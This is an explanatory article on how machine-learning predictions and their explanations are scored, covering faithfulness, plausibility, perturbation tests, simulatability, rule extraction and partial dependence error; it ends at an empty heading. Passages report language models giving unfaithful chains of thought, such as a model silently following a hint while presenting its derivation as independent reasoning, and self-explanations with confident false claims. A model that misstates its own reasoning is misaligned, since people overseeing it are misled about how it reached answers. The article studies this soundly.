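# Scoring explanations and predictive models: separately or together

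## What are predictive quality and explanation quality?

Predictive quality and explanation quality are two measurements of a machine-learning system. Predictive quality is how well the system's outputs match the true answers. Explanation quality concerns the account that comes with an output, such as the list of reasons in a letter refusing a loan. It can mean how accurately the account describes what the system did or how convincing people find it, and an account can be accurate or convincing without being both. Researchers usually measure predictive quality and explanation quality separately.

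A model is a program that turns an input into an output. In machine learning, its internal numbers come from fitting past examples, without a programmer writing out the rules. For a bank's loan model, the input is an application form listing income, existing debts, time in the current job and postcode. The output, or prediction, is "will default" or "will repay". The true answer is what the borrower went on to do. The bank knows this only for loans it granted, so it tests the model on old loans. An explanation is whatever the system supplies as the reason for a prediction.

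### Forms of explanation

A feature attribution gives each part of the input a number for its influence on the output. For one applicant the numbers might be +0.5 for debts, +0.1 for a short time in the job and −0.2 for income, where a positive number pushes towards "will default". In a text the parts are words, and in an image they are pixels or patches. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a well-known way to get such numbers. LIME makes many randomly altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the outputs, with the copies nearest the original counting most. The weights in this sum are the explanation, and the sum approximates the model only near that input.

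Supporting facts are sentences or passages that a system selects as evidence for its answer. For *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) asked crowd workers to write questions that require reading more than one Wikipedia paragraph and to mark the sentences they had used. The dataset has about 113,000 questions, and a system can return both an answer and its evidence for each. One question is about the area of the desert that has Ghanzi, a town in Botswana, in its middle. One supporting sentence places Ghanzi in the Kalahari, and another gives the Kalahari's area as 900,000 km².

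Free-text explanations are sentences that the system composes itself and that need not quote the input, such as "her repayments already take up more than half of her income". Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, groups the systems that write them by whether they predict and then explain, explain and then predict from the explanation, or learn to produce both together. The order matters because text that a system writes after settling on an answer cannot have helped produce it.

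A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. Sun notes that developers adopted it mainly because it raised accuracy on reasoning tasks. The steps also happen to be readable. The answer can depend on them, but is not guaranteed to.

### Scoring the predictions

Say the bank tests its model on 100 old loans, of which 20 ended in default. The model predicts 25 defaults, 15 of them correctly. It therefore misses 5 defaults, raises 10 false alarms and correctly identifies 70 good loans. Four standard scores can be calculated from these counts.

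- Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are right: (15 + 70) / 100 = 0.85
- Precision, the share of predicted defaults that are real: 15 / 25 = 0.60
- Recall, the share of real defaults that the model caught: 15 / 20 = 0.75
- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) ≈ 0.67

Accuracy alone can overstate how good a model is when one outcome is rare. A program that predicted "will repay" for everyone would have an accuracy of 0.80 on these loans but catch no defaults.

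*Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two sources of error. The model may poorly approximate the relationships in the data, which is a failure of what the paper calls "predictive accuracy". The explanation may poorly approximate what the model has learned, which is a failure of "descriptive accuracy". Either error can occur without the other.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and reference agreement

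Descriptive accuracy is close to what most of the literature now calls faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Later work relies on this distinction. They complain that many authors confuse the two, often without saying which they mean. Their example is a system with an extra component that is trained on human-written explanations to write its own. The component learns to produce what a person would say, so its explanations tend to be plausible, but nothing in the training ties them to what the model did.

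They worry most about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model reached its prediction. In US lending, a written rule requires explanations to be faithful. The CFPB, the federal consumer-finance regulator, says in its official interpretation of the rules on refused credit that the stated reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". The creditor need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

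Reference agreement measures how closely a system's explanation matches reasons that somebody has fixed in advance as the right ones. It is often scored with the same precision, recall and F1 as above, counting sentences or words instead of loans. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) reproduces a real system's response to the Ghanzi question. The system answered correctly, but it returned only one of the two sentences that annotators had marked. It missed the one stating the desert's area and added an irrelevant one about the size of Ghanzi. Precision and recall of the evidence are both 1/2, so its F1 is 0.5, while the answer gets a perfect score.

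*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) points out that high agreement with a reference does not show that the system used the matching evidence. The benchmark gathers seven text datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each label, and it scores agreement with those passages separately from faithfulness. It measures faithfulness by deleting the passages the model selected and checking how far the model's confidence falls. Schuff and colleagues show that agreement and faithfulness are independent with a thought experiment in which a faithful and convincing explanation keeps its wording, but the system underneath is replaced with one that decides differently. The explanation is as plausible as before and agrees with any reference exactly as well, but it is no longer faithful.

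One loan application can show how all three properties differ. Suppose the model predicts default almost entirely from the applicant's postcode, while the bank's underwriters, who read the same file beforehand, were concerned about "six recent credit inquiries".

- "Your postcode" is faithful. The applicant does not accept it as a reason, and the underwriters never wrote it down.
- "You changed jobs twice last year" sounds convincing to her. The model gave it no weight and the underwriters did not mention it.
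- "Six recent credit inquiries" matches the reference word for word. The model ignored the inquiries, and she was only comparing offers, so she finds the reason absurd.

Plausibility depends on the reader, so another applicant might find the postcode believable as a reason. Sun observes that researchers often use agreement with annotators as a stand-in for plausibility, which works to the extent that readers share the annotators' view of what counts as a reason.

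Usefulness is separate from all of these. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would soon learn to trust the answers that came with highlighted words, and would make better decisions with the system than without it. But the highlights wouldn't show which words the model had relied on.

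Terms vary between papers. Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022), in *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods*, found that researchers use "fidelity", "faithfulness" and "description accuracy" for roughly the same idea. The same term can also have different meanings. In *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of question-answering software for companies, "faithfulness" means that the evidence available to the model supports the claims in its response. This definition doesn't cover how the model arrived at the response.

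### The four-way table

Each item gets a verdict on its prediction and another on its explanation, so it falls into one of four cells. For the loan model, with explanations judged on faithfulness, the cells might look like this.

| | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct prediction** | The borrower defaulted. The model relied on her debts, and the explanation names her debts. | The borrower defaulted. The model relied on his postcode, and the explanation names his short time in the job. |
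| **Wrong prediction** | The borrower repaid. A clerk had typed her income as 3,200 instead of 32,000. The model relied on that figure, and the explanation reads "annual income of 3,200". | The borrower repaid. The same typing error misled the model, but the explanation names a thin credit history. |

In the lower left cell, which newcomers tend to find odd, the prediction is wrong but the explanation is good, because anyone who reads it can see the missing zero. Ribeiro and colleagues built a real case of this by training an image classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier labelled a husky in snow as a wolf, and LIME's explanation picked out the snow. The researchers showed 27 graduate students ten predictions, eight of them correct, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3,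 and the number who named snow as a feature it might be using rose from 12 to 25. The students had all taken a machine-learning course and the classifier was bad by design, so the figures do not show how often ordinary users would catch an ordinary fault.

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) gives an example for the upper right cell. Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, was given a mathematics problem. Without a hint, it chose option E, which was wrong. When the prompt hinted at the correct option, B, the model wrote a coherent derivation of B and never mentioned the hint. A reader who saw only the second response would take it for genuine problem-solving.

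"Good explanation" has to be defined before anyone fills in the table, because the same item can belong in different cells under different definitions. *Aligning Eyes between Humans and Deep Neural Network through Interactive Attention Alignment* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2022) has an earlier table of this type, for a model that classified people in photographs as men or women. Its columns record whether people find the model's focus reasonable. If the model focuses on a bicycle beside a man and labels him correctly, the result counts as unreasonable and accurate. If it focuses on a man's beard but labels him incorrectly, the result counts as reasonable and inaccurate. The husky would count as unreasonable and inaccurate in that scheme, since snow is no reason to call an animal a wolf, but its explanation is good if judged by faithfulness. A yes-or-no column is also a simplification. Jacovi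 and Goldberg argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, in which case somebody has to choose a cut-off.

*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has a table of real counts. Two annotators read chains of thought that four language models wrote in response to questions of logic, mathematics, biology and general fact.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer** | 605 | 185 | 790 |
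| **Wrong answer** | 189 | 204 | 393 |
| **Total** | 794 | 389 | 1,183 |

The columns call for some caution because nobody can observe the models' internal reasoning. The annotators judged faithfulness by visible signs such as skipped steps or one-sided justification, so they could have marked a smooth rationalisation as faithful. The counts also depend on the version of the data. Angdembay and colleagues tallied the benchmark's public release and found 682 correct and faithful, 107 correct and unfaithful, 281 wrong and faithful, and 233 wrong and unfaithful. Correct but unfaithful items make up about 16% of the total in the paper and 8% in the release.

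Even so, the published table shows that the two totals don't determine how many items have both a correct answer and a faithful explanation. Accuracy is 790 / 1,183, or 67%, and the share of faithful explanations is 794 / 1,183, also 67%. With those totals, the number of items with both could be anywhere from 401, about a third of all items, to 790, which would mean every correct answer had a faithful explanation. Finding the actual number, 605, requires checking both verdicts on each item.

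Joint assessment evaluates both predictions and explanations and reports how the two qualities occur together. The four-way table is one form of it. Another is a conditional score, which averages explanation quality over only the correctly answered items (605 / 790, or 77%). Reporting one average for predictions and another for explanations is not joint assessment, because the averages don't show how often a correct prediction comes with a good explanation.

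A joint score is, more narrowly, a single number computed from both qualities. HotpotQA's public leaderboard ranks systems by a joint F1 that combines the scores for answers and for supporting facts. A gated score is a simpler kind of joint score that gives an item no credit unless its answer is correct. If each correct answer with a faithful explanation earns one point and everything else earns nothing, the chains of thought above score 605 / 1,183, or 51%. A set in which 51% of the answers were correct, all with faithful explanations, would get the same score, though its table would be quite different.

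## Why score an explanation without asking whether the model is right?

Researchers who compare explanation methods usually report the model's accuracy once and then score the explanations without referring to it again. They reason that an explanation describes a model, so it should be judged on whether it describes the model correctly, even if the model is wrong.

### The usual procedure

A typical evaluation has five steps.

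1. Train a model on labelled examples.
2. Measure its accuracy or F1 on test examples it has not seen, and report the result.
3. Freeze the model, so that its internal numbers no longer change.
4. Run several explanation methods, such as LIME and its competitors, on the same test inputs.
5. Score the explanations, average the scores for each method, and rank the methods.

The true answers are not used after step 2, so a method can score as highly for explaining a wrong prediction as for explaining a right one.

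### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Comprehensiveness, a common score for step 5, is the deletion test from the ERASER benchmark. DeYoung and colleagues paired it with a second score, sufficiency. Both are perturbation tests, which change the input and measure how much the output changes. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) write them as follows, where x is the input text, R is the set of words the explanation selects, and s is the probability the model gives to the class it predicted for x.

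- Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)
- Sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

Comprehensiveness is high when removing the selected words lowers the model's confidence in its prediction, which suggests that the model was relying on them. Sufficiency is low when the selected words alone are nearly enough to produce the prediction, so a lower score is better despite the name.

Suppose a model is given the review "The plot is thin, but the acting is superb and moving" and predicts "positive" with probability 0.90. Three explanation methods select different words.

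| Selected words | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb", "moving" | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| "superb" | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| "but" | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The first explanation is best on both scores, but the order of the other two depends on the score. Deleting "superb" makes little difference because "moving" is still there, so "superb" ranks below "but" on comprehensiveness, though it ranks above it on sufficiency.

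Suppose the review is sarcastic and its true label is "negative". Every number in the table stays the same, because neither formula contains the true label.

To score a feature attribution, evaluators often take its few highest-scoring words as R. They can also test its numbers directly with a score called infidelity. This is the squared difference between the change in the model's output that the attribution predicts and the change that occurs, averaged over many alterations of the input. It doesn't use the true label either. If an attribution gives "superb" a weight of 0.30 and deleting the word lowers the probability by only 0.04, the squared error is 0.26², or about 0.07.

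Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these three scores can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that whoever chooses a score has to justify it by the explanation's purpose, rather than treat the choice as a neutral technical decision. So even when the model's accuracy is left out, explanation quality has no single agreed score.

### Simulatability

Simulatability is the degree to which an observer can predict a model's outputs with the help of its explanations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two ways to test this, taken from a 2020 paper by Hase and Bansal. In forward simulation, the observer sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the observer sees an input, its output and an explanation, then predicts the model's output for an altered input. For the loan model, an observer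 might read that the model predicted default because of an applicant's debts, then say whether it would still predict default if her debts were halved.

The evaluator marks the observer's answers against the model's predictions. If the model wrongly predicts that a reliable borrower will default, an observer who expected that mistake gets the point, while one who correctly judged that the borrower would repay does not.

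An observer may predict the model's behavior well without any explanation, so the test needs a baseline. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people and language models make predictions before and after seeing the explanations. Sun trains a second model to act as the observer and compares its F1 with and without explanations in its input.

Comparing an explanation with a baseline can remove all of its apparent benefit. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations that two language models gave of their own behaviour, using five other models as observers. The explanations did not improve the observers' predictions. After the researchers trained the two models to explain themselves, the new explanations improved the weaker observers' predictions but worsened the stronger observers' predictions, because the explanations contained confident, specific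 claims that were often wrong.

General knowledge of the task can also be mistaken for knowledge of the model. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of explaining classifiers for diabetes, credit risk and reoffending. They scored an explanation by whether it predicted which way a change to the input would move the classifier's output, so guessing would score 0.5. A language model scored highest, at 0.74, although it had no tools for examining the classifiers and relied on what it already knew about such tasks. The researchers then removed the most important feature from each dataset and retrained the classifiers. On the reoffending data, the language model's score fell from 0.78 to 0.54. FAX, a method that checks each claim by querying the classifier, averaged 0.70 before the change and 0.71 after it. Kim and colleagues treat the result as a diagnostic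 because retraining alters a classifier in other ways too. Still, it suggests that an explainer can score well by describing the world when the model's behavior happens to match it.

For their main test, the researchers used models whose behaviour was hard to predict from prior knowledge. They trained three players for Crafter, an open-world survival game, rewarding one for finding diamonds and another for collecting items, and penalising the third for attacking monsters. A language model used each explanation to make five predictions about what the player would do in an altered situation, and the researchers ran the player to check them. FAX scored 0.46 and the best alternative scored 0.20. An explanation could score well by revealing that a player avoids fights, whether or not that is a good way to play.

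Researchers disagree about what simulatability measures. Kim and colleagues use it to test faithfulness, while *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* treats it as a measure of usefulness. The latter also warns that a language model acting as the observer can bypass the explanation. Under both interpretations, a correct prediction is one that matches the model's behaviour.

### What the field measures

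Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) give the broadest picture of current practice in *Unifying VXAI*. They read 866 papers in full, kept 362 that proposed a way to score explanations without human participants, and sorted the proposals into 41 groups of similar metrics. Eighteen groups directly address faithfulness, which they call fidelity, and twelve address plausibility. Other groups measure properties such as brevity, running time, or whether similar inputs get similar explanations.

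The largest group, with 119 papers, compares explanations with reasons that come with a dataset. Either annotators marked these reasons, or researchers built the data around a known rule. The next largest group has 75 papers and includes the comprehensiveness and sufficiency metrics.

None of the 41 groups scores the accuracy of the model being explained. This count follows from the review's descriptions of the groups, though the review does not state it. In five groups, some variants use accuracy or a related measure of error as a means of scoring the explanation.

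- Some perturbation tests record the drop in accuracy, instead of confidence, when they remove the features that an explanation ranks highest.
- Retraining tests remove those features from the training data, train a new model and see how much worse it performs.
- For explanations that name influential training examples, researchers delete the examples, retrain and measure the change in error.
- For explanations that consist of a simpler imitation model, they measure how often it agrees with the original. One variant can use the true labels as the reference instead.
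- For explanations in terms of higher-level concepts, one test trains a second model to reconstruct the original's internal state from the concepts, and measures how well predictions made from the reconstruction perform.

The first three use the change in performance as evidence, so a model gets no credit for starting out accurate. The largest group compares an explanation with a dataset's known reasons, which makes sense only if the model uses those reasons. Researchers commonly infer that it does from its correct predictions. Dembinsky and colleagues repeat a 2022 paper's advice to include only inputs that the model classified correctly and confidently. This produces a conditional score, but the purpose is to keep the model's errors from affecting the explanation method's score.

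The count is zero partly because the reviewers limited the review to "properties that reflect the explanation rather than the underlying model". They also left out a metric called Explanatory Power, partly because it measures the performance of the model and the explanation together. The review therefore shows how thoroughly the field's classification separates the two qualities, but not how many researchers assess them jointly.

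In their survey of fifteen earlier surveys, Löfström and colleagues instead list model performance as one aspect of explanation quality, alongside criteria for the explanation and for the user. They write that all three are necessary and that it is "likewise essential to distinguish" them.

### Rule extraction and the fidelity-accuracy dilemma

The separation goes back to attempts in the 1980s and 1990s to make neural networks understandable by extracting rules or decision trees from them. A decision tree is a series of simple tests on the input that ends in a prediction. An extracted tree makes its own predictions, so researchers could compare these with both the true answers and the network's answers.

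Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, defined the two scores in the way that became standard. Accuracy is the percentage of test examples that the tree classifies correctly, and fidelity is the percentage on which the tree and the network agree. Their algorithm, TREPAN, which they tested on four datasets, labels the training examples with the network's answers instead of the true ones and generates further examples for the network to label. It then extends the tree where its agreement with the network can improve most.

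| Dataset | Network's accuracy | Tree's accuracy | Tree's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (DNA) | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein coding (DNA) | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The promoter results show how the scores can diverge. A DNA sequence either is a promoter or isn't, so whenever the tree and the network disagree, exactly one of them is right. They disagree on 14.3% of the examples, and the network is 3 percentage points more accurate, so the network alone is right on 8.65% of the examples and the tree alone on 5.65%. The network is wrong on only 9.4%, and the tree is right on more than half of those. Those correct answers help someone who wants correct classifications, but they make the tree a less faithful account of the network.

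Zhou (2004) named this conflict the fidelity-accuracy dilemma in *Rule Extraction*. For an input x, let N(x) be the network's answer, R(x) the answer from the extracted rules, and h(x) the true answer.

- Fidelity = 1 − Prob[R(x) ≠ N(x)]
- Accuracy = 1 − Prob[R(x) ≠ h(x)]

When the network gets an input x wrong, so that N(x) ≠ h(x), the rules lose accuracy if they reproduce its answer and fidelity if they give the true one. Perfectly faithful rules are therefore exactly as accurate as the network, even when less faithful rules would be more accurate.

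Fidelity and accuracy conflict only on inputs the network gets wrong, which limits the size of the conflict. The rules' accuracy can differ from the network's by at most the share of inputs on which the two disagree. The heart-disease tree agreed with the network on 94.1% of inputs, so its accuracy had to be within 5.9 percentage points of the network's 84.5%.

Zhou traced the dilemma to a 1995 framework that required both fidelity and accuracy, along with consistency and comprehensibility. He argued that this confused two goals. Someone who wants an accurate and readable classifier is using the network as a tool and should drop fidelity, while someone who wants to understand the network should drop accuracy. Zhou calls accuracy "useless" for understanding the network, and adds that rules more accurate than the network are undesirable because they cannot show how it works.

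In this debate, "accuracy" means the accuracy of the explanation. Most feature attributions and highlighted passages make no predictions about the world, so for them the word can refer only to the accuracy of the underlying model, as it does in Murdoch and colleagues' term "predictive accuracy." Zhou's argument still applies to explanations that do make claims about the world, including those in which a language model describes what a sensible classifier would do.

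### The case for separate scores

The basic argument is that an explanation should be judged on how accurately it describes what the model did. An X-ray that clearly shows a broken leg is a good X-ray. In the same way, "the model refused her because of her postcode" is a good explanation if that is what the model did, however bad the reason. Lowering the score because the model was wrong would penalise an accurate explanation for the model's mistake.

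A developer debugging a model needs to know which feature caused a wrong prediction. Shanklin and colleagues point out that an unfaithful explanation could hide the source of the error and lead the developer to fix the wrong thing. The loan model in the earlier example made 15 mistakes in 100 predictions. A gated score would give all 15 explanations zero, so a method that identified the cause of every mistake would score no better on them than one that named features at random.

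Rewarding accuracy could be even more harmful when explanations make their own predictions. A tree extracted from a network would score higher for correcting the network's mistakes, and a developer who read the tree would not see those mistakes.

Auditors have a similar need. An applicant whom a lender wrongly refused needs the true reasons at least as much as anyone else. Gating is also hard in practice here, because nobody can check whether refused applicants would have repaid. Auditors can still query the model to test whether the stated reasons match it.

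Freezing the model also allows a controlled comparison of explanation methods. Suppose method A has a faithfulness score of 0.70 and method B has 0.80. If one team tests A on a model with 95% accuracy, another tests B on a model with 80% accuracy, and both multiply the two numbers, A gets 0.665 and B gets 0.64. The less faithful method scores higher because its model was more accurate. (Faithfulness scores from different models may not be comparable anyway.) If both methods are tested on the same frozen model, multiplying by accuracy shrinks both scores by the same proportion and leaves the ranking unchanged, so it adds no information about which method is better.

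Separate scores also help locate a fault. Dembinsky and colleagues describe an image classifier whose explanation highlights an unexpected region. The model may be using the wrong evidence, or the explanation may misrepresent a model that works properly. A person cannot tell which by looking at the picture. A faithfulness score that excludes correctness can help distinguish the two cases, whereas a low combined score could result from either.

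### Where the case stops

These arguments are convincing when somebody has already chosen the model and wants to know what it does, as in comparing explanation methods, debugging, or checking the reasons given for a decision. They are reasons not to let the model's correctness affect its explanation's score, but they don't justify leaving either one out of a report.

Scores for the explanation alone don't settle which system to use. A hospital choosing between two diagnostic systems is comparing different models, and faithful explanations would not make up for frequent mistakes. Someone deciding whether to rely on a single answer also needs more than a faithful explanation. Löfström and colleagues call the relevant quality appropriate trust, which they measure by whether users can tell correct predictions from wrong ones. When people use explanations to learn about the world, for example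 about the causes of a disease, they can learn something false from a faithful explanation of a mistaken model.

Separate scoring is also harder when one system produces both the answer and the explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues note that faithfulness requires a separate model for the explanation to be faithful to. For a decision tree that people read directly, they suggest measuring predictive performance instead. With a chain of thought, changing the reasoning can change the answer, so an evaluator cannot always vary one while holding the other fixed.

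Systems that select evidence and then answer from it have the same problem, because retraining can change both outputs. *Why do you think that?* (2020) lists answer F1 and agreement with annotators' evidence in separate columns. On a set of film reviews, one system trained without marked evidence scored 92.0 for answer F1 and 1.2 for evidence agreement. A version trained with marked evidence scored 91.4 and 12.4. Anyone choosing between them must decide whether the better agreement is worth losing 0.6 points of answer F1, and the separate columns don't show whether the system matched the annotators' evidence on the reviews it answered correctly.

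## What goes wrong when only one of the two is scored?

A faithfulness score does not show whether a model's predictions are correct, and an accuracy score does not show which features the model relied on to make them. Even together, the two scores do not show whether another equally accurate model would have relied on the same features. The case for joint assessment rests on these gaps. They lead people into real mistakes, but none of those mistakes requires a joint score to avoid.

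### Explanations read as facts about the world

Someone who asks why a model predicts a disease often wants to learn about the disease. A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average prediction changes with one feature. According to *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026), the plot "elucidates the nature of the relationship between target and feature". The target is the real outcome, but the analyst calculates the plot from the model's predictions.

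Suppose each extra year of smoking truly adds 2.0 points to a measure of lung damage. Two teams each train a model and run an explainer on it.

| | True effect | Effect the model learned | Effect the explainer reports | Distance from the model | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| **Model B** | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

A's explanation is perfectly faithful, so a ranking by faithfulness puts it first. But a doctor who wants to know what smoking does gets a better answer from B. The error in the reported effect is the sum of two others:

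reported − true = (learned − true) + (reported − learned)

For A this is −0.8 + 0 = −0.8, and for B it is −0.1 − 0.4 = −0.5. The errors can also cancel. If model C learned an effect of 2.5 and its explainer reports 2.0, the report is exactly right even though both the model and the explainer are wrong.

### The parts of the error

Real models learn curves more often than single numbers. To calculate partial dependence at 20 years of smoking, an analyst sets years of smoking to 20 for everyone in a dataset, leaves their other features unchanged and averages the model's predictions. Repeating this for other values gives the curve.

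Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2021), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, defined the true curve that a model's partial dependence curve should match. They apply the same procedure to the true function, which gives the real average outcome for every combination of features. That function is known only in simulations, but defining it lets statisticians treat the model's curve as an estimate with an error. They proved that if a learning algorithm's predictions are right on average over many training sets, its partial dependence curves are too. They call this condition on the predictions critical and hard to test. Many algorithms are designed to violate it, allowing a small systematic error so that their predictions vary less.

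Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, extended the analysis to curves calculated from a limited number of examples. At any point on the curve,

expected squared error = (model bias + estimation bias)² + training variance + estimation variance

- Model bias is the average gap between the algorithm's predictions and the truth, over many training sets.
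- Estimation bias is systematic error in calculating the curve from the model. For partial dependence it is zero if the analyst uses examples that the model did not train on.
- Training variance is how much the curve moves when the algorithm trains on a new sample.
- Estimation variance is how much the curve moves when the analyst calculates it from a different sample. It shrinks in proportion to the number of examples.

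Model bias and training variance come from the model, and the two estimation errors come from the explanation. Comparing the curve with the model can therefore detect only the estimation errors.

Heiß and colleagues measured these errors on data simulated from three known formulas, with samples of 1,250 and 10,000. They trained two kinds of model. One adds up smooth functions of single features and pairs of features, and the other, XGBoost, adds up many small decision trees. They tuned one version of each model well and deliberately set another to overfit, meaning that it learned accidental patterns in the training data. They calculated the curves in three ways: from the training data, from a held-out fifth of the data, and by cross-validation, which here means training five models, each without a different fifth of the data, and averaging their curves. They repeated every combination 30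 times.

Computing the curve on the training data added negligible bias, while using the smaller held-out set usually increased the variance. Cross-validation generally gave the lowest variance for partial dependence and helped most when the model overfitted.

The results also show that a faithfulness check can miss most of a curve's error. One formula was x₁ + x₂²/2 + x₁x₂ plus noise, where x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9. Since x₂ averages zero, the true partial dependence curve for x₁ is a straight line that rises by 1.0 for each standard deviation of x₁. With 10,000 examples, a fifth of them held out, the tuned XGBoost curve had a mean squared error of 0.180, which is a typical error of about 0.42. Variance contributed only 0.004, and the rest was model bias, since the curve came from held-out data. Someone checking the curve against the model would have missed this bias, which made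 up about 98% of the error.

### Why better predictions do not guarantee better effects

Trusting explanations only from models that predict well does not fully solve this problem. In the same simulation, the overfitting XGBoost model predicted new examples worse than the tuned one, but with held-out data its curve was further from the truth for only one of the two features. The table also gives results for accumulated local effects (ALE), another kind of curve, which Heiß and colleagues compared with the true ALE curves.

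| Mean squared error | Partial dependence, x₁ | Partial dependence, x₂ | ALE, x₁ | ALE, x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tuned (better predictions)** | 0.180 | 0.123 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| **Overfitting (worse predictions)** | 0.103 | 0.270 | 0.065 | 0.078 |

The odd result on x₁ probably arises because partial dependence changes one feature while leaving correlated features where they were. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both gender and pregnancy status. Varying one without the other produces inputs that describe pregnant men. The model's predictions for these inputs are extrapolations, and test accuracy is little guide to their quality because the test data contain no such people. ALE largely avoids the problem by moving each example only a short distance from its real value and adding up the small changes in the prediction.

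Hooker and Mentch demonstrated the same fault in permutation importance, which measures how much shuffling one feature's values among the examples increases a model's error. They simulated an outcome to which five features contributed equally. When two of the five had a correlation of 0.9, random forests (averages of many decision trees) and neural networks ranked those two above the other three, and often above a feature with a 20% larger effect. Linear models ranked the features correctly.

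Even when features are uncorrelated, models that differ little in accuracy can differ greatly in the effects they estimate. *Performance and Interpretability Comparisons of Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms* (Liu, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2022) compared random forests, XGBoost and neural networks on simulated data. For yes-or-no outcomes, it scored predictions by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random forests had only modestly worse AUROC than the others but were consistently the worst at recovering the true partial dependence curves. Their curves were too flat at both ends, because averaging many trees pulls predicted probabilities away from 0 and 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions, so it doesn't fall when a model's probabilities move closer together but stay in the same order.

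Even the best possible predictor, with a perfectly faithful explanation, can mislead. Suppose the risk of a disease rises with body weight, and a clinic records each patient's weight with clothes on and the weight of the clothes. The best model subtracts the second from the first. Its partial dependence curve for clothing weight therefore slopes downwards, wrongly suggesting that heavier clothes protect against the disease. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor because it is unrelated to the outcome but helps the model cancel noise in another feature. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives the curve for the best possible classifier in such a case and finds that it is flat only if the two features are uncorrelated.

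### True to the model or true to the data

A defender of separate scoring can reply that these examples fault explanations for not doing something they were never meant to do. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right explanation depends on whether the user wants to know about the model or about the world. They compared two versions of Shapley values, a feature attribution method that divides a prediction among the features by averaging over every order in which the features could become known. To fill in the features that are still unknown, the interventional version draws values without regard to the known features, while the observational version draws values that tend to occur with the known ones.

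Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from four features, which did not include body mass index. Body mass index received no credit under interventional values, but it did under observational values because it is correlated with features the model used.

For a refused loan applicant, that second answer is a mistake. Using data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, Chen and colleagues set each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average, one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking than when they followed the observational one. They also took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. Here the observational ranking found more of the 40, although it assigned importance to genes the model did not use. It was less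 faithful by the usual definition, but more useful to a biologist studying the disease.

Better labelling could also prevent some misreadings. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-year-old who is told that she would get a loan if she had $14,000 in her account instead of $4,000. She plans to save for two years, assuming the advice will still hold when she is 34 and earning more. The explanation does not guarantee this, and with some models her assumption would be false. The paper proposes that whoever supplies an explanation should attach a card stating which conclusions it supports. One sample card states that raising an applicant's savings will work only if he does not open a checking account, and that changing jobs could alter the decision. These statements are all about the lender's model,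 so someone can check them without knowing whether the model is right about who repays.

The reply works for the applicant and the auditor, but not for the biologist or the epidemiologist, who use the model only to learn about something else. They need to know both how good the model is and how faithful the explanation is.

A joint score would not measure how close a reported effect is to the true one. Suppose the true effect is 2.0, and someone scores each model and each explainer from 0 to 1 by how close it came to its target, then multiplies the two scores. Model A learned 1.2, so it gets 0.60, and its explainer reported 1.2, so it gets 1.00. Model C learned 2.5, so it gets 0.75, and its explainer reported 2.0, so it gets 0.80. Both products are 0.60, yet A's reported effect is off by 0.8 and C's is exactly right. Separate scores at least place A's error in the model. In a simulation,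 researchers can measure the reported effect's distance from the truth directly. With real data they can't, so poor model accuracy is a good reason not to read an explanation as a fact about the world, but high accuracy does not make that reading safe.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

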